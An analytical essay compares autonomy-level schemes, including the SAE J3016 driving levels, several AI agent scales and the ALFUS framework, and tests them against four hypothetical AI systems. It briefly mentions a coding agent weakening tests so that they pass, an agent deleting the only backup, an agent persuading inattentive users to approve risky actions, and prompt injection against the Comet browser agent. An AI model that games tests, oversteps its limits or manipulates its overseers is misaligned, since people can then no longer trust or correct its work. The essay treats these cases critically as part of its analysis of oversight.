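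Many drivers misunderstand the levels. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, attributes this largely to the levels being written from an engineer's point of view rather than a driver's. Some Tesla owners left the driver's seat while Autopilot, a level 2 feature, was running. Suppliers advertise "Level 2-plus", but Wendling says there is no such level because a person either has to pay attention or doesn't. Koopman (2021), in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, proposes categories based on who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other aspects of safety, and wants a single picture to explain them.

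Wendling answers that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". SAE International publishes a simplified chart for everyone else, although the chart's designers never found a correct way to draw the task of watching the road. J3016's own guiding principles include being useful to the media and in public discourse, which weakens this answer. Lay readers also aren't the only ones who get the levels wrong. *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) says that statements about the levels are too often inaccurate and stresses the need to get them right in standards and regulations.

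Another complaint is that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like steps towards a goal. An article from Technology and Society argues that a scheme that points in one direction, without considering whether the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap". The Defense Science Board had made a similar complaint about the military's levels. The J3016 committee denies that level 4 is better than level 2 or that manufacturers should build the levels in order, and the headings of its definitions now read "Level or Category". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, credits the document with giving engineers common terms and, over time, recognising the roles of people. That is a good defence of the vocabulary, but the numbers still encourage people to aim for higher levels.

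### Testing the argument for transfer

Drivers can learn from the levels what they are expected to do. Similar levels could do the same for the user of a chatbot or the owner of an agent only if the AI system's work resembled driving in five respects. The table below gives an assessment of how far each test system meets these conditions.

| Premise | Advice chatbot | Service voice agent | Coding agent | Overnight agent |
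|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is bounded | No | Yes, if it only handles refunds | Partly | Depends on its instructions |
| Its conditions can be stated in advance | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Failure shows itself in time | Often not | Sometimes | Often, if the tests are good | Often not |
| Someone is ready to take over | A user is present but may not be able to judge | Only if staff are on call | Yes with approvals on, perhaps with them off | No |
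| A safe stopping state exists | Usually, but not with a person in distress | If staff can take the call | Usually, for files with saved versions | Only if someone has designed one |

Driving is much the same job in every car, and J3016 can list its parts. The service voice agent's job is nearly as well bounded if it can only look up orders and issue refunds. The advice chatbot's user can go from a recipe to chest pains in one message. The coding agent starts with a definite request, but it chooses its own intermediate goals and may replace a whole software library to fix one test. This is a bit like changing a car's destination, a choice that J3016 leaves out of the driving task. An overnight agent told to list new invoices has a bounded task. If its owner tells it to improve a test score, the goal is clear but the range of possible methods is very wide.

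An operational design domain is useful partly because level 3 and 4 features enforce it. They don't switch on outside their domain, and they have to detect when they are about to leave it. Software can enforce some limits on AI systems just as firmly, and these limits are clearer than a driving condition such as "fair weather". A company can cap the voice agent's refunds at £50, a programmer can confine the coding agent to one folder, and the overnight agent's owner can connect it to only two accounts.

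Limits that depend on meaning are harder to enforce. A rule that the advice chatbot must not answer medical questions works only if the system can recognise them however users phrase them. A caller who first asks about a late parcel may turn out to be frightened or confused, and the overnight agent may open an email that somebody wrote to mislead it. Cars have a milder version of this problem. A level 3 feature that needs visible lane markings may continue through a short gap in them, so it has to determine when the gap has become too long.

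A driver feels a burst tyre at once, and a level 3 car has to detect failures in its own driving system and alert the driver. A language model's mistakes can be harder to notice, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The person who signed a tenancy agreement on the chatbot's advice may discover the mistake only when they try to move out. Customers will probably report a refund from the voice agent that is too small, but not one that is too large. Tests are a good way to catch the coding agent's mistakes, unless the agent has weakened them to make them pass. The overnight agent's failure might be obvious from an error message, or hidden in a neat spreadsheet with the wrong figures.

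Under J3016, the person at level 3 isn't expected to notice every fault. It gives the example of glass falling out of a wing mirror, which doesn't affect how the system drives. With a chatbot or an agent, the harm may come from a fault that nobody notices.

Even when the alarm works, the person it alerts has to be able to take over. J3016 requires the person at level 3 to be qualified and able to drive, as well as receptive. The chatbot's user is present but may have asked for advice because they can't judge the matter themselves. The voice agent's customer has no access to the company's systems, so the fallback has to be a member of staff. A programmer who approves each action comes closest to meeting J3016's requirement, although the 97% approval rate for Claude Code raises doubts about how carefully some programmers check. With approvals off, the programmer may be unavailable when the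 agent needs help.

A level borrowed from driving would be especially misleading for an agent that runs overnight with nobody ready to take over. A driving feature qualifies as level 4 by handling its own fallback, so running without a person isn't enough to put the agent at that level. If the agent can't deal with its own failures, it is more like a level 3 car operating without the driver it needs to take over.

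The last premise, that there is a safe way to stop, also fails. Even if Smith is right about the definition, the aim for a car is fairly clear, which is to leave traffic and stop. But the overnight agent might be moving customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete, and staff may arrive in the morning to find half the customers apparently missing.

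Database designers partly solve this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Programmers keep earlier versions of files, so they can undo the coding agent's unfinished edits. Neither method can recall an email that an agent has already sent. The voice agent could also stop after paying a refund but before recording it, and the customer might then get the money twice. A safe stop in software is often possible, but someone has to design it for the particular job, and for some actions no safe stop exists.

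A conversation may not have a safe stop either. Suppose a user tells the advice chatbot that they don't want to go on living. Ending the chat stops the program but may leave the person alone at a dangerous moment, and continuing carries risks too. Under Smith's distinction, the expected condition might be that a trained person joins the conversation, while a chatbot without tools can only suggest contacting someone and keep replying. If its developer defined a safe stop as whatever the chatbot could manage, every chatbot would have one. The voice agent could do better by transferring the call, if somebody answers.

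### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the driving levels can be usefully adapted to AI agents in general. Their scale also has six levels. The "principal" is usually the person or group directing the agent, though it can be another AI system.

| Level | Name | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.0 | No autonomy | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
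| A.1 | Restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Intermediate | Most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | High | All tasks independently, in certain circumstances | Provides oversight when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 | Full | All tasks | Nothing |

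The first three levels follow the driving scale closely. A.1 resembles a car that controls either its steering or its speed, and A.2 resembles one that controls both while the driver stays alert. But J3016 has a fixed list of driving subtasks, and there is no such list for AI agents. Fixing a failing test could be one task or four, depending on whether running the test, opening the file, editing it and running the test again count separately. So "a single task" and "most tasks" have no definite meaning until someone decides how to divide the work into tasks.

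At A.1 and A.2, a person still watches the agent, through direct oversight or by staying engaged. At A.3, the agent works alone until it needs to ask for a decision. J3016 treats that kind of help differently. A car that asks someone in a control centre for advice and then does its own driving can still be at level 4, while an agent that works the same way would be at A.3. The same number on the two scales therefore doesn't mean the same division of roles.

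A more important difference is who provides the fallback. A level 4 car must reach a safe stop without anyone's help, while at A.4 the principal maintains oversight for when the right circumstances don't hold, for example because the agent is behaving abnormally. In that respect A.4 is closer to level 3 driving automation than to level 4. No level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires the agent to bring its work to a safe state. They mention irreversible effects under efficacy, which is one of three further dimensions in their framework, along with goal complexity and generality.

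These levels only outline the operational design domain. The words "certain circumstances" at A.4 correspond to a limited domain, and A.5 removes the limit, as level 5 does. But J3016 expects a domain for every feature from level 1 to level 4, and an agent at A.2 needs its limits stated at least as much as one at A.4.

The test systems are also hard to place because each level combines what a system can do with how much supervision it gets. The advice chatbot fits A.1 reasonably well, since it produces answers and the user does everything else. The coding agent is at about A.2 with approvals on and A.3 with them off, if it still stops for important decisions. The voice agent could be at A.4 if staff watch for unusual cases. The overnight agent has no oversight while it runs, which suggests A.5, but it may not be able to do all the tasks in its job, which would rule A.5 out. J3016 mostly avoids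 this problem because its levels describe the roles that a design assigns.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle the ladder problem better than J3016. They state that full autonomy is not a desirable goal for AI systems unless a system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Their purpose for the scale is also modest. They want it to help decide where different kinds of oversight are needed. A rough ranking may be enough to distinguish an agent that follows a fixed workflow from one that acts independently, but the owner of an overnight agent would need more than that to judge whether it can safely run until morning.

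### What is worth borrowing

The two most useful parts of J3016 for AI systems are the stated domain and the named fallback, and both can be used without assigning a level. For the overnight agent, the owner could write that it works between 10 pm and 6 am, reads two named accounts, changes only a copy of the database and sends nothing outside the company. The owner could add that if a step fails twice or the agent finds data it doesn't recognise, it undoes any unfinished change, stops, and alerts an engineer who has agreed to respond within 15 minutes. This description is much more informative than "level 4 agent", and a tester could check most of it.

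Stating the fallback for each kind of action would also show which actions lack one. The database copy has a good fallback, because the company can delete the copy and start again. Payments to outside suppliers may have none, since the money could be gone before the engineer wakes up. If so, the owner would do better to forbid overnight payments than to search for the right level.

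## Levels defined by the role left to the user

Since 2023, several research groups have written autonomy scales for language-model systems. Most grade a system by its relation to the user, including who plans the work and who can change it once it has started.

### Levels that capability unlocks

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. It rates performance on five levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", where a system outperforms every human. It separately describes six levels of autonomy, which depend on how people use the system.

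| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example | One risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing new |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skill |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks | Summarising documents | Over-trust |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI agree goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program | Treating the AI as a person |
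| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does parts of the work | Scientific discovery | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works alone | The AI pursues goals that people don't want |

Each level is "unlocked" at a certain step of performance, when people could successfully use AI in that way. For example, the consultant level is possibly unlocked once a single-purpose system is "competent" and likely unlocked once it is "expert". Better performance gives designers and users more levels to choose from, but they can still choose a low one. Morris and colleagues point out that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive or taking a driving test will need a car that doesn't drive itself.

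Level 5 is hard to apply because its definition includes good judgement. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system acts in line with people's wishes without continuous oversight and knows when to consult someone. The overnight agent works with nobody present even if it lacks that judgement, in which case it is too independent for level 4 but doesn't qualify for level 5. The paper listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but companies now offer agents that run unattended. The models may have become good enough, or companies may have released the agents before they were.

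### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, whereas Morris and colleagues name theirs after the AI's. The two scales are easy to confuse because both use the word "consultant", which refers to the AI at Morris and colleagues' level 2 and to the user at Feng and colleagues' level 3.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must have |
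|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it | It acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback as well as a yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck | It asks for approval, under conditions the user can set |
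| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five levels to show that the levels don't depend on the model. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At every level, the agent uses the same model, which can operate a computer through its screen. The agent can also browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with the user.

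**At L1**, the user decides to look for reports first and data later. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user presses a button. When the user opens a code editor to chart a dataset, the agent offers to complete lines of code.

**At L2**, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user assigns the reading to the agent and handles the hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over the reading.

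**At L3**, the agent does most of the work and asks for guidance. The user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, so the agent rewrites its plan. Later it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over the work.

**At L4**, the user says in advance which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It ignores articles it can't open, chooses its own datasets, and returns to the user only when an analysis tool needs an access key. Before writing the report, it proposes a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

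**At L5**, the agent does everything from the original request to the finished report, with charts and code. If something blocks it, it keeps trying or changes its approach. The user can read the log or turn the agent off.

The user gradually loses control as the level rises. By L3 they can no longer take over the work, by L4 they have little say in the plan, and by L5 they can't veto one action without stopping the agent entirely. Losing control can also change the report, since an L4 user may never learn of the paywalled article that an L2 user could have decided to pay for.

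Feng and colleagues suggest L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise and L4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. L1 and L2 also suit people who want to learn a skill, even if the agent could do the whole task. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of L5 usually outweigh the benefits, because small errors can build up over many steps when nobody corrects them. They make exceptions for sealed environments and for work so complex that a person's input would make it worse.

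### How far autonomy is a design decision

Feng and colleagues draw their main thesis from this example, arguing that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and the environment it works in. Even a weak agent can run alone on a simple task. They also object that earlier scales, including Morris and colleagues', associate powerful models mainly with the higher levels, when a better model could also make a better L1 assistant.

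The thesis is convincing for the two ends of the scale, where a fixed setting can require approval for every action or for none. It is less convincing for the middle levels. An L3 agent has to work out when to consult its user and what that user is likely to know. An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are important enough to need approval, unless the user has listed them all. Feng and colleagues list both problems among the open questions for developers.

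Suppose an L4 agent is tidying a company's files and doesn't realise that one folder contains the only backup. It deletes the folder without asking, as an L5 agent would. The agent was assigned L4 autonomy, but a gap in its capability led it to exercise more. Morris and colleagues similarly think that their own levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system can tell when to ask for help. Developers can reduce the problem with fixed rules, such as blocking every deletion until the user approves, but these rules interrupt the user more often.

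Others have started to use the five levels to assess risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is a reasonable default, but Feng and colleagues' levels don't account for what an agent can access. Their example of a calculator that runs unsupervised in the background would be near the top of the scale, while an agent that makes large payments after a single click could be lower, and an assessor who looked only at the level would then put the stricter controls on the calculator.

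### Control over the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade something else. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and their scale concerns how far the model controls the flow of the program around it, meaning what the program does next. It has five levels:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The program might simply display a summary.
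2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written, such as sending a complaint to the billing team or the repair team.
3. The model chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. The model decides whether the program should take another step, as in the agent loop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues expect users to provide less input and developers to write less of the code as the level rises. They argue that people therefore give up more control at higher levels, which is central to their case against fully autonomous agents. But users can keep some control while developers give theirs up. The coding agent writes and runs code even when the programmer has to approve every command, so it is at the top level whether approvals are on or off. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the approval setting greatly changes the agent's level.

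The Hugging Face levels have a practical advantage because an inspector can often determine a system's level by reading its program, without watching anyone use it. But the inspector won't learn whether a person can stop an action. The table below shows where the test systems would probably fall on the three scales.

| Test system | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
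|---|---|---|---|
| Advice chatbot | 2, consultant | L1, operator | Lowest |
| Service voice agent | 4, expert | L3 if the customer is the user; L4 or L5 if the company is | Fourth |
| Coding agent, approvals on | 3, collaborator | Features of L1 and L4 | Highest |
| Coding agent, approvals off | 4, expert | L4, if it still asks when stuck | Highest |
| Overnight agent | 5, if its judgement is good enough | L4 if it can wait for its owner; otherwise L5 | Fourth, or highest if it writes code |

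### How the AI Agent Index classified real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to apply the user roles to products. Kevin Feng, who led the work on the five roles, is a co-author of the survey. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates and selected 30. Each had to reach at least L2, make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things on a computer and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be public and easy to set up, and either attract wide interest or come from a major developer. The advice chatbot would not qualify because it only converses, and the service voice agent probably would not because it has a single purpose.

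Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, including its autonomy level, and a second person checked every entry. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and explored some products themselves, but ran no experiments. The levels therefore mostly describe assigned autonomy. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

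| Type of product | Number | Usual level | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1–L3 | The user sends a request, the agent works on it, and then it waits |
| Browser | 5 | L4–L5 | The user starts a task and has few chances to intervene |
| Enterprise, during design | 13 | L1–L2 | A business sets up the agent, often with AI help |
| Enterprise, once deployed | The same 13 | L3–L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent |

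The individual entries vary more than these ranges show. The range for chat is based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in ordinary use, but the category also includes Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on the user's behalf. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code at L1–L4 and ChatGPT Agent at L2–L4. They rate "deep research" higher, at L3–L5, although it is a mode inside an ordinary chat product.

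Browser agents also differ in the role they leave to the user. Perplexity's Comet continues by itself once a task has started, and Staufer and colleagues found no way for the user to intervene before it finishes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas has a "watch mode" in which the user can follow critical actions as they happen. Being able to intervene matters because security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands, and a user who can't interrupt the agent may be unable to stop it from following them.

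HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, has different autonomy levels in design and deployment. A business sets up the agent at L1–L3, with approvals on by default, but the agent runs at L5 when changes in the company's data trigger it. Breeze is also one of four products with no documented way to stop an agent. An emergency off switch is the only control L5 requires, so Breeze would fall outside the scale if it actually has none.

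In their entry requirement, Staufer and colleagues treat Feng and colleagues' L2 as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate" level, at which an agent does most tasks alone and asks for input on critical decisions. That sounds much more like L3, where the user is a consultant. Researchers who know both scales well can disagree with a plain reading of them, so a company shouldn't use a lookup table to convert levels from one to the other.

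The AI Agent Index website counts 13 products with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that only four disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. According to the index's *Further Details*, the entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025. The website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest in June 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared since. The Claude Code entry therefore predates Anthropic's decision to start many new sessions in auto mode.

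### Hard cases for the role scales

A programmer might ask Claude Code to explain a file and then let it rewrite the file without asking for approval. The first use is at about L1 and the second at about L4. "L1–L4" is a correct label for the product, but it covers almost the whole scale, so it doesn't help the programmer much. A label for the current mode would be more useful.

Staufer and colleagues worry that people using a chat product may not realise when a request will lead to real actions. A study by Shome and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Lassiter and Bent, provides some evidence for this. Some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to send a prompt because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

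The scales also depend on identifying the user, which can be hard. Feng and colleagues treat whoever makes the initial request as the user. A customer who phones the service voice agent is therefore the user, and the agent is at about L3 because it asks for details and preferences. The company's staff don't affect the level, even though they could stop a mistaken refund. If an incoming email starts an enterprise agent, the sender may not know that the agent exists. Staufer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking at whether anyone takes part while the agent works.

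The user may also be another AI. In Feng and colleagues' example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot requests information from a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the medical agent stops to ask about symptoms, it has consulted its user, even if the chatbot replies with a guess instead of asking the person.

This can make a group of agents look much more closely supervised than it is. Suppose a company runs one L5 agent that directs ten L1 agents. Ten of the eleven agents are at the lowest level, although no person takes part in the work. Anyone reporting the levels could prevent the confusion by stating whether a person or a program fills each role.

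Approvals make an agent's level hard to determine because they appear at both L1 and L4. An L1 user has planned the work and can compare each request with that plan, while an L4 agent makes its own plan and requests approval only for what it considers important. The coding agent with approvals on makes its own plan but requests approval for every action, so it has features of both levels. If the programmer approves every request without reading it, the agent is close to L5 in practice.

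Feng and colleagues recognise this danger and ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They warn that an agent with goals contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also conclude that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. Users may find it harder to answer an L3 agent's questions without thinking, because a question like "Which of these three datasets should I use?" can't be answered with a yes, though a tired user can still pick the first dataset.

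The advice chatbot is at L1 because its user asks every question and makes every decision. Suppose the user asks whether to accept a job in another city, the chatbot recommends it, and the user moves. Feng and colleagues expect an L1 agent to avoid making choices that depend on the user's preferences. The chatbot should therefore have asked about those preferences, such as how the user felt about leaving friends behind, or explained the considerations without choosing. This requirement is useful, and the four-stage model of automation has no equivalent. But a chatbot that breaks it stays at L1, since it still isn't carrying out any of the work.

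Morris and colleagues at least acknowledge this danger, listing over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks of an AI that only acts as a consultant. It also exists in the L1 version of the economics report, where the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. A user who accepts every suggestion and reads only the summaries still counts as the operator, even though the agent has chosen most of the evidence.

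## Whether autonomy is one quantity or several

A single autonomy level is a fair summary if autonomy is one quantity or if its parts rise and fall together. In the test systems, they don't seem to. The overnight agent runs alone for hours but may only be able to read files, while the service voice agent talks to a customer throughout and can pay out the company's money.

### Three scores for unmanned vehicles

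US government agencies had a similar problem with drones, robot trucks and other vehicles that have nobody aboard. In 2003, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought more than 20 government organisations together for the first of 17 workshops on the subject. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the results. They point out that nobody considers a washing machine highly autonomous just because it needs no help during a wash. ALFUS therefore has three separate scores:

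- Mission complexity depends on things like the number of subtasks, the amount of planning and the need to work with other vehicles.
- Environmental complexity depends on how difficult the surroundings are. One proposed measure divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would be correct. In an open field every move is fine, so the ratio is 1. If only one direction in ten avoids a ditch, it is 10.
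- Human independence depends partly on how much of the mission a person spends intervening, how much of the plan a person wrote, and how detailed the instructions are. A person may assign a whole mission or control individual motors.

Each score runs from 0 to 10. For human independence, 0 means remote control, 4 means a person interacts with the vehicle 36% to 65% of the time, 7 means 6% to 35% of the time, and 10 means almost never.

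The workshops originally used "levels of autonomy" for the whole framework, but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for human independence alone. An ant and a sophisticated robot can then have the same autonomy level, while the other two scores show how different their situations are. This also seems the right way to handle the washing machine, which is highly autonomous during a wash but does an easy job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) similarly examines AI agents' autonomy as a function of task complexity, which it approximates by counting the smallest steps in a workflow.

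The three scores aren't fully independent. Every mission takes place in an environment, so a minefield could make both more complex, and the workshops considered merging those two scores.

An agent's independence from humans may itself be more than one quantity. Suppose one programmer spends an hour writing a detailed plan and then leaves a coding agent alone for an hour. Another programmer types one sentence and answers the agent's questions every few minutes. The first programmer did more of the planning and the second intervened more, so it isn't obvious which agent was more independent.

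### A profile with four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give a system several scores, one from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. One dimension is autonomy, which they score on their driving-based scale. Another is efficacy, which is how much the system can affect its surroundings. The third is goal complexity, which rises from one simple aim to many subgoals that the system has to balance and, at the top, to goals it generates itself. The fourth is generality, which rises from a single speciality to every kind of human cognitive task.

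| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 3 for autonomy because it chooses and plays its moves without supervision, although people start and end the games. It scores only 1 for efficacy because it can only affect the game. It scores 2 for goal complexity because it pursues one aim, winning, through a long sequence of moves, and 1 for generality because it can only play Go. AlphaGo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and below it on the other three dimensions.

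Some systems can be ranked without deciding which dimension matters most. Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, so it ranks higher however they are weighted. But Waymo's car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality, so their order depends on the weights. Only three of the six pairs in the table have the same order under any weighting.

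The efficacy score already combines how much control a system has with whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on physical objects. A robot with slight control over physical objects and a program with complete control of a simulated world both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these values heuristics and expect the weightings to need adjustment. The score also has no clear place for a bank transfer by the overnight agent, which happens outside a simulation but needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object.

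*AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI describes "agenticness" in terms of goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Three of these closely resemble the ALFUS scores. Researchers seem to agree broadly on what to record besides independence, but not on the exact list.

### The claim that levels are a fallacy

A more radical objection is that chatbots and agents don't belong on the same scale at all. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven legal and policy frameworks and concluded that several commit a "levels of autonomy" fallacy. Their argument has four steps:

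1. A chatbot makes a single inference pass, which means that the model receives a prompt, produces some text and stops.
2. An agent runs a loop with tools, so it can take many actions before it stops.
3. The loop is a difference in structure. A developer creates an agent by adding the loop, and taking people away from a chatbot would not have the same effect.
4. Chatbots and agents therefore differ in kind, so a common scale based on how much people are involved misses the distinction that matters.

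The structural point is sound, since leaving the advice chatbot alone for a night wouldn't enable it to send an email. The claim that chatbots make a single pass is weaker. It is true of the advice chatbot, which has no tools, but a user of an ordinary chat product may start a loop just by asking about today's news.

A loop also doesn't determine how independently an agent acts. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the tool call, and a developer can add that step to any number of calls. If the coding agent makes 40 tool calls, the programmer could confirm all 40, only the four that delete files, or none, so 0, 36 or 40 calls would run without confirmation. The agent's autonomy therefore has degrees under their definition.

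Reid and colleagues require an agent to have a loop, but grade its autonomy by how often it pauses for approval. An article in eVTOL News argues that "autonomous" is binary in aviation, because an aircraft is either supervised during a given task or it isn't. Even if that is right, an aircraft performs many tasks, and the share it performs without supervision can vary.

People can also be absent when there is no loop. For example, an email filter might call a language model once for each message and delete whatever the model labels as spam. Its structure resembles the chatbot's, but nobody checks the deletions. Whether a system has a loop and whether people are involved are therefore separate questions, and both matter.

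Systems that differ in kind may still be measurable on a common scale, just as ice and steam can both be given a temperature in degrees. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) combines differences in kind and degree by setting a threshold for each of its dimensions of agenticness, with higher levels above it.

At least one scale, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), covers both chatbots and agents. It has six levels, from a system that only answers prompts to a swarm of agents, and defines them by the rights a system exercises without a person involved at the moment of action. The right to use tools starts at level 3, to act at level 4 and to delegate work at level 5. A swarm that needs approval for every action is hard to place on this scale, because it has the structure of the top level but not the rights.

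Osmond and Jego don't entirely avoid degrees either. They call a small model "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can write to a database, and they warn that a rule limited to "Level 4 or 5" systems would leave out "Level 3" agents that already have tools and a loop. The warning is sensible, because an inspector who knows only a system's level may not know whether it has a loop or what tools it can use, and should check both separately.

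### Where three scales disagree

People who accept a common scale still have to choose one. The table below ranks the test systems from 1 (least autonomous) to 4, with each system's level in brackets. It assumes that the coding agent runs with approvals off, that the customer is the voice agent's user, that the overnight agent can do its whole job without waiting for help, and that the overnight agent's owner has to look up what it did.

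| Test system | Human-factors scale (1978) | Driving-based scale (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | User-role scale (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice chatbot | 1 (2–4) | 1 (A.1) | 1 (L1) |
| Coding agent | Joint 2 (7) | 2 (A.3) | 3 (L4) |
| Service voice agent | Joint 2 (7) | 3 (A.4) | 2 (L3) |
| Overnight agent | 4 (8) | 4 (A.5) | 4 (L5) |

The advice chatbot always ranks lowest and the overnight agent always ranks highest, but the order of the coding agent and the voice agent depends on the scale. They tie on the human-factors scale because both do the job and then report it. The voice agent ranks higher on the driving-based scale because it handles all ordinary refunds alone, while the coding agent still asks about critical decisions. The voice agent ranks lower on the user-role scale because it needs details and preferences from the customer.

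A company with time to review only two of these systems would pick the overnight agent and then, depending on which scale it used, either the voice agent or the coding agent. If the company counted itself, rather than the customer, as the voice agent's user, the voice agent's rating would rise to L4 or L5, at least as high as the coding agent's, even though the software was the same.

With approvals turned on, the coding agent would clearly rank second on the human-factors and driving-based scales. On the user-role scale, it would have features of both L1 and L4, so it could tie with the chatbot or keep its previous position.

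### What happens when the weights change

Another approach is to score several features and combine the scores into one number. Huang and colleagues considered this and concluded that a single index was probably too simple. They give three possible sets of scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set adds up to 15, although a vehicle with the second set does simple missions with little help and one with the third does complicated missions in easy surroundings.

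They also found that averaging scores is sometimes inappropriate. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly probably can't carry out complicated tactics, however good its tactical software is, so they suggest using the lower of the two scores in such cases.

The weights also cause problems. In one of their examples, a subtask scores 6 and 8 on two measures with weights of 1 and 1.2, and they calculate (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the total weight of 2.2, rather than by the number of measures, would give about 7.1. With their formula, two perfect scores of 10 would combine to 11. They left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total.

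The choice of weights can also reverse the order of two systems. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an "autonomous monitor" that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff but can't change any official record. The table below compares the overnight agent, assuming it works like this monitor, with the voice agent, which finishes each call in minutes but pays refunds that are hard to recover. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10. The last two columns give weighted averages, with the weights in the same order as the scores.

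| System | Run length | Permissions | Difficulty of undoing | Weights 60%, 20%, 20% | Weights 20%, 40%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight monitor | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Service voice agent | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

With the first set of weights, the monitor's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.0, well above the voice agent's 3.8. With the second set, the voice agent is well ahead. If permissions and difficulty of undoing share the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when run length's weight crosses 5/12, or about 42%. Testing the systems can't establish whether the right weight is 40% or 45%, because that depends on what the person using the score cares about.

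Using the highest or lowest score instead of an average wouldn't settle which system is more autonomous, because the monitor has the higher maximum (9 against 7) but the lower minimum (1 against 2).

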